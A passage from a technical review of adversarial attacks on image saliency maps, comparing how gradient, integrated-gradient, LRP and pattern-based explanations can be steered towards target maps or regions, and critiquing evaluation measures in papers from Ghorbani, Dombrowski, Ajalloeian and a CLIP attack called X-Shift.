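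*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), has the same gap. It summarises the findings of Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues as a change in the map of at least some amount $C$. This describes an untargeted attack and leaves out the main result of the 2019 paper.

A targeted claim therefore needs map-to-target similarity, together with the similarity between the original map and the target. Photographs often have their subject near the centre, so two unrelated maps may already be somewhat alike. A final correlation of 0.8 with the target is strong evidence if the original map's correlation was 0.1, but weak evidence if it was 0.7. A simple way to express the improvement is

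$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(h(x+\delta),\, h^t)}{\mathrm{MSE}(h(x),\, h^t)}$$

This measure is 1 if the attack reaches the target exactly, 0 if the map is no closer than before, and negative if it is further away. Dombrowski and colleagues report map-to-target similarity for their main attacks. When they tested a defence, they plotted the correlations with the target and with the original map separately, so readers can see whether the defence only blocks the attacker's map or also restores the original.

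When the target is a region, the natural measure is the share of total importance inside it before and after the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues gave examples of their region attack but no averages, because each image needs its own target region. An automatic rule for choosing the region would make averages possible.

### Whether people can see the perturbation

Researchers usually support the claim that a perturbation is "imperceptible" with a numerical limit, a similarity score or their own inspection of the images. Ghorbani and colleagues, for example, let each pixel value change by at most 8 levels out of 255. Dombrowski and colleagues set the condition $\|\delta\| \ll 1$, which would be extremely strict if taken literally. In an image with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 1 changes a typical value by only about two-thirds of a brightness level, while changing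 every value by 8 levels gives a length of about 12. In practice, Dombrowski and colleagues compared the original and attacked images by squared error, correlation and SSIM, inspected the results by eye, and put all of them online for readers to judge.

No numerical test fully captures how visible a perturbation is. Changing every pixel value by 0.03 gives the same mean squared error as changing 1% of them by 0.3, but the second perturbation would probably be much easier to see. A limit on the change to each value distinguishes the two but ignores the surroundings, even though noise stands out more in a clear sky than in grass. SSIM takes the surroundings into account. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 lowers it to about 0.5 in a perfectly smooth window but only to about 0.99 in a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging SSIM over the whole image can still hide a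 few windows with low scores. Pesce and colleagues, who use SSIM for this purpose, point out that visibility also depends on the viewer.

The effect of a limit can also depend on the scale of the pixel values. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, the attack stops when the image's mean squared error reaches 0.001, and no colour value may change by more than 8 levels. If the values run from 0 to 1, the 8-level limit already keeps the error below 0.00099, so the stopping rule would never apply. The error is presumably measured on another scale, such as that of the standardised values many networks take as input.

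Direct tests on people are rare, and the closest ones concern other kinds of explanation. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) reports a survey in which people judged whether an image, shown alone or in a pair, had been tampered with. They did little better than chance when the perturbation changed only the predicted class, but much better when the explanation also had to fit the new class, because this required larger perturbations. Evidence that people miss ordinary adversarial perturbations may therefore not apply to attacks that also control an explanation.

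People might also become suspicious of the map itself. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants generally noticed nothing wrong with manipulated explanations, even though these made their decisions less fair. They rated the explanations as no less transparent or useful than those from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. However, these explanations were not image maps. A heatmap that highlights the wrong object might go unnoticed, but one that displays a sentence would surely attract attention.

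### What counts as the same output

"The prediction did not change" can mean that the label, the probabilities or the logits stayed the same. Checking only the label is the weakest test. Ghorbani and colleagues relied on it, but they also report that confidence did not change significantly.

Probabilities can hide a change in the logits. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the predicted class leads by 10 in logits, which gives it a probability of 0.99995. If the lead falls by a fifth, to 8, the probability is still 0.9997. If all the logits stay the same, the probabilities do too. Comparing logits is the more relevant test for most maps because those maps explain a logit. Dombrowski and colleagues checked the label, the confidence, the full set of probabilities and the logits.

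The predicted label can change even when the probabilities change very little. Babadi and Karimipour attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reported the largest change in any class's probability. In their comparison with ordinary attacks, the label changed in cases where this figure was only 0.0014 to 0.0061. This is probably because their formula converts similarity scores into probabilities without the scaling factor that CLIP uses in training, which would leave all the probabilities close together. They also report whether the label changed, which is more informative here.

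How strictly an attack holds the output constant affects how robust a map appears. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) gives the output term, applied to the logits, a weight of $10^6$. Dombrowski and colleagues used that weight for probabilities, but only 10 for the logits of the same network. If both papers calculate the term in the same way, the 2026 attack was much more tightly constrained, which could make every attribution method in the comparison look more robust than it is.

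### No shared benchmark

Targeted map attacks appear to have no shared benchmark. In *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, Nur and Sadat (2024) listed benchmarks for explanation methods but knew of no established one for attacks on them. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) catalogues the attacks but does not supply a common test. Sarpong and Commey's table of evaluation measures covers whether a map reflects the model and how stable the map is, but not how close it is to an attacker's target.

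Nur and Sadat's experiment shows how much the result depends on what the maps are compared with. They compared maps with outlines of the objects in the images, before and after ordinary attacks on the label. Accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73% under one attack and 45.50% under another, but the maps' agreement with the outlines hardly changed. They suspected that their measures were not sensitive enough. The maps may also have stayed on the object while the network misidentified it.

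The closest thing to a standard test is the setup of Dombrowski and colleagues' main experiments, which Vitrack Tamam and colleagues and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* both reused. But the image pairs are random, and the three papers stop their attacks at different points and report different scores, so readers can't rank the attacks from the published numbers.

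## How gradient, integrated-gradient, LRP and pattern-based maps respond

In their main experiment, Dombrowski and colleagues brought all six kinds of map close to a chosen target. But each kind depends on the image differently, which affects the targets an attacker can reach and how much the image has to change.

### One hundred attacks per method

The researchers ran 100 attacks per method on a pretrained VGG-16, each with a random pair of ImageNet photographs. The attacked images closely resembled the originals, and their maps closely resembled the target maps, by all three of the researchers' similarity measures. The researchers present the results as box plots and do not rank the methods.

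Every attacked image kept its label. For every method, the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001, measured as the length of the vector of changes in class probabilities. No single probability can change by more than that length, so in a typical attack no class gained or lost more than a few tenths of a percentage point.

Dombrowski and colleagues attacked all six methods on VGG-16, but only the gradient map on the other three ImageNet networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The manipulated gradient maps came about equally close to their targets on all four networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a VGG-16 to about 92% accuracy, attacked only the LRP map and showed two example images.

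Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, repeated the attack on VGG-16 for four of the methods, using the original settings and averaging over 100 images. For each measure, they report how much the map's similarity to the target increased, which corrects for any initial similarity.

| Map | Gain in correlation with target | Gain in top-10% overlap | Mean squared change to image |
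|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the average correlation before the attack was at most 0.26 for the gradient and 0.18 for integrated gradients. The attacks therefore turned maps that had little in common with their targets into fairly close copies. The tables do not include changes in the network's output, so the evidence on those comes from the original experiment.

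Rieger and Hansen also report the fall in the map's squared error, which was 3.5 times as large for guided backpropagation as for the gradient. The attack didn't necessarily work 3.5 times as well, because a given gain in correlation lowers the squared error more when the maps are more sharply peaked. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.3 times the average score for guided backpropagation maps and 1.3 times for gradient maps.

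### Maps that change only when a unit switches

The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution have a similar structure. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each map is a sum of fixed pieces, one for each unit that is on. If unit $j$ receives $z_j$, has input weights $w_j$ and has output weight $v_j$, the three maps are

$$\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{gradient}}(x) &= \sum_{j:\, z_j > 0} v_j\, w_j \\
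h_{\text{guided}}(x) &= \sum_{j:\, z_j > 0,\; v_j > 0} v_j\, w_j \\
h_{\text{pattern}}(x) &= \sum_{j:\, z_j > 0} v_j\, p_j\, (w_j \odot a_j)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $a_j$ is the pattern for unit $j$, and $p_j$ is that unit's entry in the output neuron's pattern. The formula for PatternAttribution leaves out an overall scale, which doesn't affect the comparison with the target. The image affects all three sums only by determining which units are on, so the attacker needs the softplus copy for guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution as well as for the gradient.

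Guided backpropagation leaves an attacker fewer ways to change the map, because units that lower the output contribute nothing to it. In the extreme case of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 when $x$ passes 1, so an attacker with an image near that point can change the gradient map. No attack can change the guided map, which is 0 everywhere because the function's only unit has a negative output weight. Guided maps can vary more in deep networks, because whether the backward signal at a unit is positive can depend on the image.

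This may be part of why attacking guided backpropagation took about four times as much squared change to the image as attacking the gradient in Rieger and Hansen's tests. The original settings are an unlikely cause, because they give both methods the same learning rate and number of steps. Another possible reason is that guided maps depend heavily on the image's structure. Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation as failing a check by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in which the map should change substantially when the network's weights are randomised. If the map mostly traces the edges in the photograph, an attacker who leaves those edges in place has to overcome their effect on the map. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

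To attack PatternAttribution, the attacker needs the patterns as well as the network's weights. Dombrowski and colleagues learned the patterns from part of the ImageNet training set. The patterns stay fixed during the attack, and they can make some target maps impossible to produce. If a pixel's pattern entry is zero for every unit connected to it, its score is zero whatever the image. This happens to the second pixel in the toy example by Kindermans and colleagues, where the pattern is $(1, 0)$. Zero entries are unlikely to protect a part of the image in VGG-16, because a convolutional network applies the same filters, and so the same patterns, at every position.

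### Pixels at the baseline

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and integrated gradients multiplies the pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline. If that value or distance is zero, the pixel scores zero however sensitive the network is to it. To put importance there, the attacker has to change the pixel as well as the gradient. Suppose the baseline is black and the attacker raises a black pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.031. To score as much as a pixel with a value of 0.5, the altered pixel needs an average gradient about 16 times as large. Making a message appear across a black night sky would therefore be much harder in these maps than in a plain gradient map.

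Ghorbani and colleagues used the average colour of ImageNet photographs as the baseline, so pixels of that colour scored zero, rather than black ones. An attacker who knows the baseline can choose a photograph with few such pixels where the target map is bright.

Integrated-gradients scores also have a fixed total during the attack, because they add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline, and the attack holds the image's output constant. In practice, this constraint rules out hardly any target maps, because the comparison with the target ignores the signs and overall scale of the scores.

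For example, suppose two pixels' scores must add up to 0.3 and the scaled target is $(0.25,\ 0.75)$. Both $(0.075,\ 0.225)$ and $(-0.15,\ 0.45)$ add up to 0.3, and both match the target when their absolute values are scaled to add up to 1. The sum would matter more if the attacker had to match signed scores on their original scale.

### What averaging over a path changes

A more substantial obstacle is that integrated gradients combine gradients from the whole line between the baseline and the image. The attacker controls only one end of that line. If the image moves by $\delta$, the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line moves by $t\delta$, and the baseline does not move at all. The same factor appears in the derivative that the attack follows. For two different pixels $i$ and $j$,

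$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 t\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)\, dt$$

Kinks count almost fully near the image but little near the baseline. Dombrowski and colleagues approximated the integral with 30 points, after checking that the scores then added up to about the right total. The attacker has to change the gradient at many of those points with a single perturbation.

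The two-pixel model from earlier, $g(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, shows that this obstacle depends on the baseline. The line from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ to the image $(0.50,\ 0.49)$ stays on the side where the first pixel is brighter, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$ all the way and the map is $(0.50,\ 0)$. When the attack changes the image to $(0.49,\ 0.50)$, the line stays on the other side and the map becomes $(0,\ 0.50)$. All the attribution moves from the first pixel to the second, as it does with gradient times input.

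The same thing happens in any ReLU network without constant terms if the baseline is zero. Doubling every pixel value then doubles the value at every unit, so the same units stay on and the gradient is the same at every point on the line. Integrated gradients therefore reduce to gradient times input, and the averaging gives no protection. VGG-16 has constant terms, so its gradient can vary along the line.

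With a baseline of $(0,\ 0.2)$, the result is very different. The line to $(0.50,\ 0.49)$ is

$$(0.5t,\ \ 0.2 + 0.29t)$$

The second pixel is brighter until $0.5t = 0.2 + 0.29t$, which happens at $t \approx 0.952$. The gradient is $(0, 1)$ for the first 95.2% of the line and $(1, 0)$ for the rest, so the scores are

$$0.5 \times 0.048 \approx 0.02 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.29 \times 0.952 \approx 0.28$$

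The two attributions add up to 0.30, the difference between the outputs of 0.50 and 0.20. The second pixel is brighter all along the line to $(0.49,\ 0.50)$, and the map is $(0,\ 0.30)$. The attack that flipped the gradient map changes this map only from about $(0.02,\ 0.28)$ to $(0,\ 0.30)$, because it changes the gradient on less than 5% of the line.

Moving the importance to the first pixel takes a much larger change. If the first pixel stays at 0.50, the map becomes $(0.30,\ 0)$ when the second pixel falls to 0.20. The output is still 0.50, but the second pixel has lost more than half its brightness, which a viewer would notice. An attacker who cannot choose the baseline may therefore be able to produce a target map with a small change for one baseline but not for another.

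Approximating the integral also affects the scores. With 30 evenly spaced points that end at the image, two points lie beyond the crossing, and the map is about $(0.033,\ 0.271)$. These scores sum to 0.304 instead of 0.30. The error is small here, but an attack optimises the 30-point map that the victim will see, not the exact integral.

### LRP follows the activations

LRP divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below according to their activations, which vary continuously with the image even while the same units stay on. Because LRP doesn't use the slope of ReLU, the attacker differentiates the activations only once, whereas attacking the gradient map requires differentiating the network twice.

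In the earlier example of the z-plus rule, inputs with activations 2, 1 and 5 received relevances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0. If the first activation rises to 3, the relevances become about 0.26, 0.34 and 0. The map changes even though no unit has switched on or off.

With these rules, the scores are never negative and sum to one. The targets in the experiment already met both conditions, so the rules did not exclude them. LRP can also assign relevance to black pixels. In the z-B rule at the pixel layer, a black pixel receives relevance through its negative weights, because brightening it would lower the neuron's input. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a weight of −0.5, a black pixel has a weighting of $(0 - 1) \times (-0.5) = 0.5$ when the neuron's relevance is divided among the pixels, and a white pixel has a weighting of 0.

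A network's wiring can restrict an LRP map much more severely. The two-pixel model can have two hidden units, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, whose sum is the output. For the image $(0.50,\ 0.49)$, $a$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.49, so $a$ receives 2% of the relevance and $b$ receives 98%. Unit $b$ passes all of its share to the second pixel, while $a$ divides its share almost equally between the two pixels, so the LRP map is about $(0.01,\ 0.99)$.

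At $(0.49,\ 0.50)$, $a$ is zero and the map is $(0, 1)$. The same step that flips the gradient map therefore hardly changes the LRP map. No other image with an output of 0.5 would help the attacker much, because the first pixel's share is at most a third, which it reaches when the second pixel is black.

If the network instead computes the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, LRP assigns nearly all the relevance to the first pixel, both before and after the step. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have opposite LRP maps, and this attack changes neither. The attack does flip their gradient maps, which are identical.

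In VGG-16, small changes to many pixels can build up over the layers and alter the activations deep in the network, which redirects the relevance. In the experiments, these changes were enough to make the map match that of another photograph. Dombrowski and colleagues' 2019 theory bounds changes only in the gradient map. They expected similar results for propagation methods such as LRP but left them to future work.

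Because the methods depend on different quantities, an attack on one may leave another largely unaffected. Rieger and Hansen attacked the guided backpropagation maps of 100 images and computed LRP maps of the same attacked images. For most images, the LRP map was less similar to its target than the guided backpropagation map was. An attacker who doesn't know which method the victim uses may therefore fail, even with full access to the network.

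### Why the rankings disagree

Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest to attack, as measured by top-1000 overlap, rank correlation and the movement of the map's centre of mass. They tested untargeted attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using SqueezeNet, a compact image network. A smaller test on 100 images added Deep Taylor Decomposition, the source of LRP's z-plus rule.

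On VGG-16, however, integrated-gradients maps matched their targets as closely as the other methods' maps did, and they had the largest gain in correlation when Rieger and Hansen repeated the experiment. Both findings can be right, because the experiments differed in the permitted perturbation, the network and the measure of success.

The size of the perturbation probably explains most of the difference. Ghorbani and colleagues capped the change to each pixel value at 8 levels out of 255 and took 300 steps, while Dombrowski and colleagues set no cap. In the repeat, the squared change to the image was 3.8 times as large for integrated gradients as for the gradient, or about 1.9 times as much change to a typical pixel value. A method that needs a larger perturbation will look robust when the change is capped, even if it looks vulnerable to an uncapped attack.

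The cap may well have ruled out many of the later attacks. It limits the mean squared change to 0.00098 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or to 0.0039 if they run from −1 to 1. The average change was 0.0102 for integrated gradients, above both limits, and 0.0027 for the gradient, between them. The changes varied widely, though. For integrated gradients, the standard error over 100 images implies a standard deviation of 0.022, about twice the average, so a few heavily altered images may account for much of that average.

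The learning rate complicates this explanation. In the original settings, it was five times as high for integrated gradients as for the gradient, and a search with larger steps may alter the image more than necessary. The path also cannot be the only cause of large perturbations, because guided backpropagation doesn't use a path and needed a change of about the same size.

Ghorbani and colleagues repeated their comparison on CIFAR-10 with a small network of their own, and integrated gradients was again the most robust method. This suggests that the ranking is not specific to SqueezeNet. All the maps were harder to change on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The researchers attribute this to the smaller images, which give an attacker fewer pixels to combine.

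The measures also test different things. An attacker may find a map hard to scramble under a tight cap but still be able to steer it towards a target under a looser one. For integrated gradients, Ghorbani and colleagues used 100 points and an average-colour baseline, while Dombrowski and colleagues used 30 points and a baseline of zero. A fair comparison would require attacking the same images on the same network under several caps and reporting the distance from both the original map and the target, which none of these studies did.

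The methods rank differently again under random noise. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, then correlated each noisy image's map with the original image's map. On an ordinary ReLU network, the average correlation was 0.32 for the gradient, 0.44 for gradient times input, 0.53 for integrated gradients, 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.91 for LRP.

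LRP was by far the most stable method under noise, but it was among the easiest to manipulate in the repeat on VGG-16. The networks and images differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but we would expect this pattern from the mathematics. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out in the activations, while an attacker chooses changes that add up. A map's stability under noise is therefore weak evidence that it can resist an attack.

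The gradient map had the smallest gain in correlation under attack, although it was the least stable under noise. Its gain may have been smallest because gradient maps contain a lot of fine, irregular detail. An attacker can reproduce the target's overall shape without matching all of that detail, so the correlation stays lower even if the two maps look alike. The black-box attack by Vitrack Tamam and colleagues led to yet another ranking, which favours guided backpropagation.

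### A broader claim than the experiments support

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey cite Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues for this result, but state it more broadly than those papers do. They write that the change in the map "can be made arbitrarily large" and extend the result to Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a convolutional layer. They describe this as a summary of the cited constructions and do not prove it.

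Neither of the cited papers attacked Grad-CAM. Rieger and Hansen deliberately left it out to concentrate on methods that earlier work had already shown to be vulnerable. Grad-CAM may be vulnerable too, but evidence for that has to come from other experiments.

The claim about size is also too strong. Both papers scaled their maps to sum to one. If no score is negative, two such maps are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and they reach that distance only when each puts all its importance on a single, different pixel. Even without the scaling, the change in a given ReLU network's gradient is bounded, because the network has a finite number of linear regions and one gradient in each. The change can grow without limit only if the network also changes. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 makes every difference between gradients 100 times as large, but it does the same to the logits.

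The survey requires the output to change by at most a constant times the size of the perturbation, which is too weak a condition to identify these attacks. If the constant is large enough, every ReLU network satisfies the condition for every perturbation, including those that flip the label. The experiments provide better evidence because they measured the changes in the output, which were tiny.

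The survey's geometric explanation treats a ReLU network's saliency map as constant within each linear region, which is true of the gradient but not of every method the survey mentions. Gradient times input varies within a region because the pixel values change even when the gradient does not.

### Newer networks

The ImageNet networks in the main experiment date from 2012 to 2016. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. No published study appears to have repeated the six-method experiment on a vision transformer, though work from 2025 and 2026 covers related questions.

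Vision transformers already use a smooth activation function, GELU, as Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) point out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. GELU's second derivative at zero is about 0.80, the same as that of softplus with a $\beta$ of about 3.2. An attacker can therefore differentiate the gradient map directly, without making a softplus copy of the network and risking that the result will fail on the original.

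A $\beta$ of 3.2 is far below the 10 to 100 in the original attack, and a smoother function tends to have a gradient that changes more slowly. But this doesn't establish that transformers have steadier maps, because a network's smoothness depends on its weights as well as its activation function. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that a softplus network can have a different $\beta$ and still produce identical outputs if its weights and biases change to compensate.

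In the available comparison, Pesce and colleagues found that their one-step, untargeted attack changed the maps of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, more than those of ResNet-18. They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT. But they measured the total change in the scores relative to the original scores, without first scaling both maps to the same total. If every score doubled, this measure would be 100%, although the heatmap would look the same. Part of the difference between the networks could therefore come from changes in scale.

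Babadi and Karimipour attacked three vision transformers from the CLIP family, with a target concept for each attack. Their maps show how closely each patch of the image matches a text, on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. They chose these maps because they consider gradient-based heatmaps often unstable on vision transformers. The attack shows that explanations of newer models can also be vulnerable, but it is little evidence about gradient, integrated-gradient or LRP maps.

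Rankings of attribution methods from older networks may not carry over to newer ones. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared methods on a convolutional network and several transformers, and measured how much the maps changed under noise. VarGrad, which adds noise to the image and measures the spread of the resulting gradients, was stable on the convolutional network but reached a sensitivity score of 73.5 on the transformer Swin-B. Attention rollout, which traces attention through the layers, scored only 0.090 on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat, so there was little structure for noise to change.

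Maps made from attention weights respond to attacks differently from gradient maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that the most an attacker can change a layer's attention depends on how sharply the layer can concentrate it. An attacker may be able to shift attention from one patch to another if the layer can put nearly all of it on one patch, but can't change the weights much if they have to stay close to equal for all patches.

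Networks with the same architecture can differ in how easily their maps change. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and found that the robustness of both gradient and attention maps depended strongly on training choices such as the learning rate. The main experiment used one pretrained copy of each ImageNet network, so a VGG-16 trained differently might be easier or harder to attack.

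## Moving importance to a chosen region

An attacker with a region target tries only to raise the share of total importance that falls inside a chosen set of pixels. Often the attacker doesn't need to copy a whole target map. For example, moving the bright part of the map away from a lesion may be enough to make a specialist doubt a correct diagnosis.

### A single number to raise

Let $A$ be the chosen region, and scale the map so that its scores are positive and sum to one. The attacker tries to raise

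$$q(x) = \sum_{i \in A} h_i(x)$$

The size of the region affects what this number means. A region that covers 10% of the image has a share of 0.1 even on a flat map, so an attack that raises the share from 0.02 to 0.1 has only brought the region up to average brightness.

Many maps can place the same share of importance in the region. If $q$ is 0.6, that share could be spread evenly over the region or concentrated on one pixel. A viewer would see a highlighted object in the first case and a dot in the second.

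The attacker can also raise the share in two ways. Let $S_A$ be the unscaled importance inside the region and $S_O$ the importance outside it, so that $q = S_A/(S_A + S_O)$. A small change in the two amounts changes the share by

$$dq = \frac{(1-q)\, dS_A - q\, dS_O}{S_A + S_O}$$

Suppose the region starts with 2 units of importance and the rest of the image has 8, so the region's share $q$ is 0.2. Adding a little importance inside the region raises $q$ four times as fast as removing the same amount outside. Once $q$ is above 0.5, removing importance from outside raises it faster.

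The attacker can bring the region's share of importance to 0.5 by raising the importance inside it from 2 to 8 or by lowering the importance outside it from 8 to 2. Lowering the outside importance doesn't make the network more sensitive to the region, but the region still looks brighter because the heatmap shows only relative scores.

### The signed-gradient attack

Ghorbani and colleagues raise the share with the following procedure, in which pixel values run from 0 to 255.

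1. Calculate the derivative of $q$ with respect to every pixel value, using softplus in place of ReLU.
2. Raise each pixel value by 0.5 if its derivative is positive, and lower it by 0.5 if the derivative is negative.
3. Clip any value that is now more than 8 levels from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are 300 altered images, one from each step.
5. Discard the images whose predicted label has changed, and return the remaining one with the largest $q$.

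Step 2 uses only the sign of the derivative, so a pixel that hardly affects the share changes as much as one that affects it a lot. This lets every pixel value use the full change that the limit allows. A value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after 16 steps, and the other 284 steps mainly refine which values end up raised and which lowered. Because the steps never get smaller, the share can fall from one step to the next, which is probably why the procedure returns the best image instead of the last.

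The procedure has no term that holds the output constant, and it uses the label only to filter the results. It could fail badly if the changes that move the map also moved the prediction. For a very simple model, $S(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, the same perturbation changes both the map and the score most. Ghorbani and colleagues showed mathematically that this need not hold for a two-layer network. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also measured the angle between the direction that changes the map most and the direction that changes the score most, and they describe the two as orthogonal. This helps explain why the label stays the same, although they measured the steepest change in the map as a whole, not a move towards a chosen region.

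In the trailer-truck example, where the map's focus moved to a cloud, the researchers outlined the cloud with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. Choosing a cloud may have made the integrated-gradients attack easier, because a bright cloud differs from the average-colour baseline. The paper's appendix has further examples in which the attack makes a different object the most important one in the image.

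Ghorbani and colleagues thought they could not obtain average results for this attack, but they could have used SLIC superpixels to choose each image's region by a fixed rule, such as always targeting the superpixel with the least importance. The evidence is therefore limited to selected examples, which show that the attack can work on ordinary photographs but not how often it does.

### Removing importance without choosing where it goes

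The same paper contains two attacks that are easy to confuse with the region attack, but neither lets the attacker choose where importance moves. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that were originally most important. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, in whatever direction is easiest.

In *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger classify top-k attacks as untargeted because many different maps satisfy the goal equally well. They call an attack "targeted" only if a single map, the target, satisfies its goal best. A region attack doesn't fit neatly into either category, because many maps satisfy its goal but all of them put importance where the attacker wanted it.

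A later line of work changes as few pixels as possible. Ajalloeian (2023), in *Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning*, minimises

$$\sum_{i \in B} |h(x+\delta)_i| + \gamma\, \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2$$

where $B$ is the set of the $k$ pixels with the highest scores in the original map. The first term removes their importance, and the second keeps the prediction the same. The attacker must also keep every altered value within the valid range.

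Blanking out the $k$ important pixels would not work, because the prediction could change. Finding the smallest set of pixels to alter is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Ajalloeian therefore uses a greedy search called GrID, which increases and decreases the number of altered pixels, taking the step that looks best at the time. The conference paper *Sparse Attacks for Manipulating Explanations in Deep Neural Network Models* (2023) compares GrID with ordinary gradient steps that keep only the largest changes. GrID altered fewer pixels and changed the maps more. It could also hide the $k$ most important pixels by altering fewer than $k$.

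One of Ajalloeian's examples also shows a trailer truck. The attack targets the 1,000 most important pixels and alters 0.3% of the image, which would be about 150 pixels at the usual size of 224 by 224. Importance moves from the truck to the background. The result looks much like the cloud example, but the attacker did not choose which part of the background became important.

The altered pixels may still be easy to see, because the stated constraints only require each one to stay within the valid range, so a dark pixel could become white. Sparse changes make more sense for tabular data, where an attacker might be able to alter two answers on a loan application but not all of them.

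An attacker may only need to remove importance. Ajalloeian describes a model that estimates bone age from X-rays of hands and relies on a letter "L" printed on the image. Someone who wants to sell the model only has to stop the map from highlighting the letter. Ajalloeian therefore replaces $B$ with any set $C$ that the attacker wants to hide, such as gender and race in a loan application.

This version can also move importance to a chosen region $A$ if the map's scores sum to one. The attacker lets $C$ be every pixel outside $A$. The importance in $C$ is then $1 - q$, so minimising it maximises $q$, the region's share. The top-k attack doesn't control where importance goes, because $B$ is usually a small part of the image and importance can move anywhere in the rest.

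According to Babadi and Karimipour, *Focus-Shifting Attack* (Huang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *IEEE Transactions on Reliability*) redirects the map towards regions that the attacker specifies while keeping the prediction consistent. Babadi and Karimipour also write that Ajalloeian's sparse attack achieves "similar effects". The sparse attack's objective, given above, does not support that comparison, since it lowers the scores of the important pixels without specifying where the importance goes.

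### Maps that compare image patches with a text

Babadi and Karimipour's own attack, X-Shift (2026), targets CLIP. Unlike the classifiers described so far, CLIP converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how closely they point in the same direction. To classify a photograph, a user supplies several texts, such as "bench" and "ground", and CLIP picks the one whose embedding is most similar to that of the whole image.

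The versions of CLIP in these experiments use vision transformers, which also produce an embedding for each patch of the image. The saliency map scores each patch by its similarity to a text:

$$s_{p,c} = z_p \cdot t_c$$

Here $z_p$ is the embedding of patch $p$ and $t_c$ is the embedding of text $c$, both scaled to length one. The user can compute such a map for any text, whether or not CLIP picks that text as the label. For example, "bench" and "ground" each give a map that scores the same patches by their resemblance to that word.

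X-Shift is meant to move the saliency map without changing the label. In the main example, the attacker wants CLIP to keep classifying an image as "bench" while its map shifts towards "ground". The attack in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* steers a vision transformer's attention map but also changes the label.

### The four losses of X-Shift

The attacker chooses a target text $t$, and the attack adjusts the pixels to reduce a weighted sum of four losses. The first concerns the map:

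$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{p \in \text{top } K} s_{p,t} + \frac{\alpha}{P-K} \sum_{p \notin \text{top } K} s_{p,t}$$

Here $P$ is the number of patches, and the top $K$ are the patches most similar to the target text. The loss falls when these patches become more similar to the text and the others less similar. The attacker specifies the text, but the photograph determines which patches resemble it. An attacker can therefore highlight the upper left corner only if a suitable text happens to match that corner, although Babadi and Karimipour say that the attack redirects the map to regions specified by the attacker.

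The second loss holds the prediction. If $z$ is the embedding of the whole image and $y$ is the original label, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot t_y)}{\sum_c \exp(z \cdot t_c)}$$

The third is a margin loss, which penalises every patch that is not more similar to the target text than to every other text by at least $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_p \max\Big(0,\ \max_{c \neq t}\,(s_{p,c} - s_{p,t} + m)\Big)$$

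This loss applies to all the patches, including those whose similarity to the target text the first loss is trying to lower.

The fourth loss is supposed to make the map sharper. The attack converts the patches' similarities to the target text into positive weights $m_p$ that sum to one, and adds

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = \sum_p m_p \log m_p$$

As written, this has the opposite effect. With two patches, equal weights of 0.5 give a loss of −0.69 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33, so minimising the loss favours the flat map.

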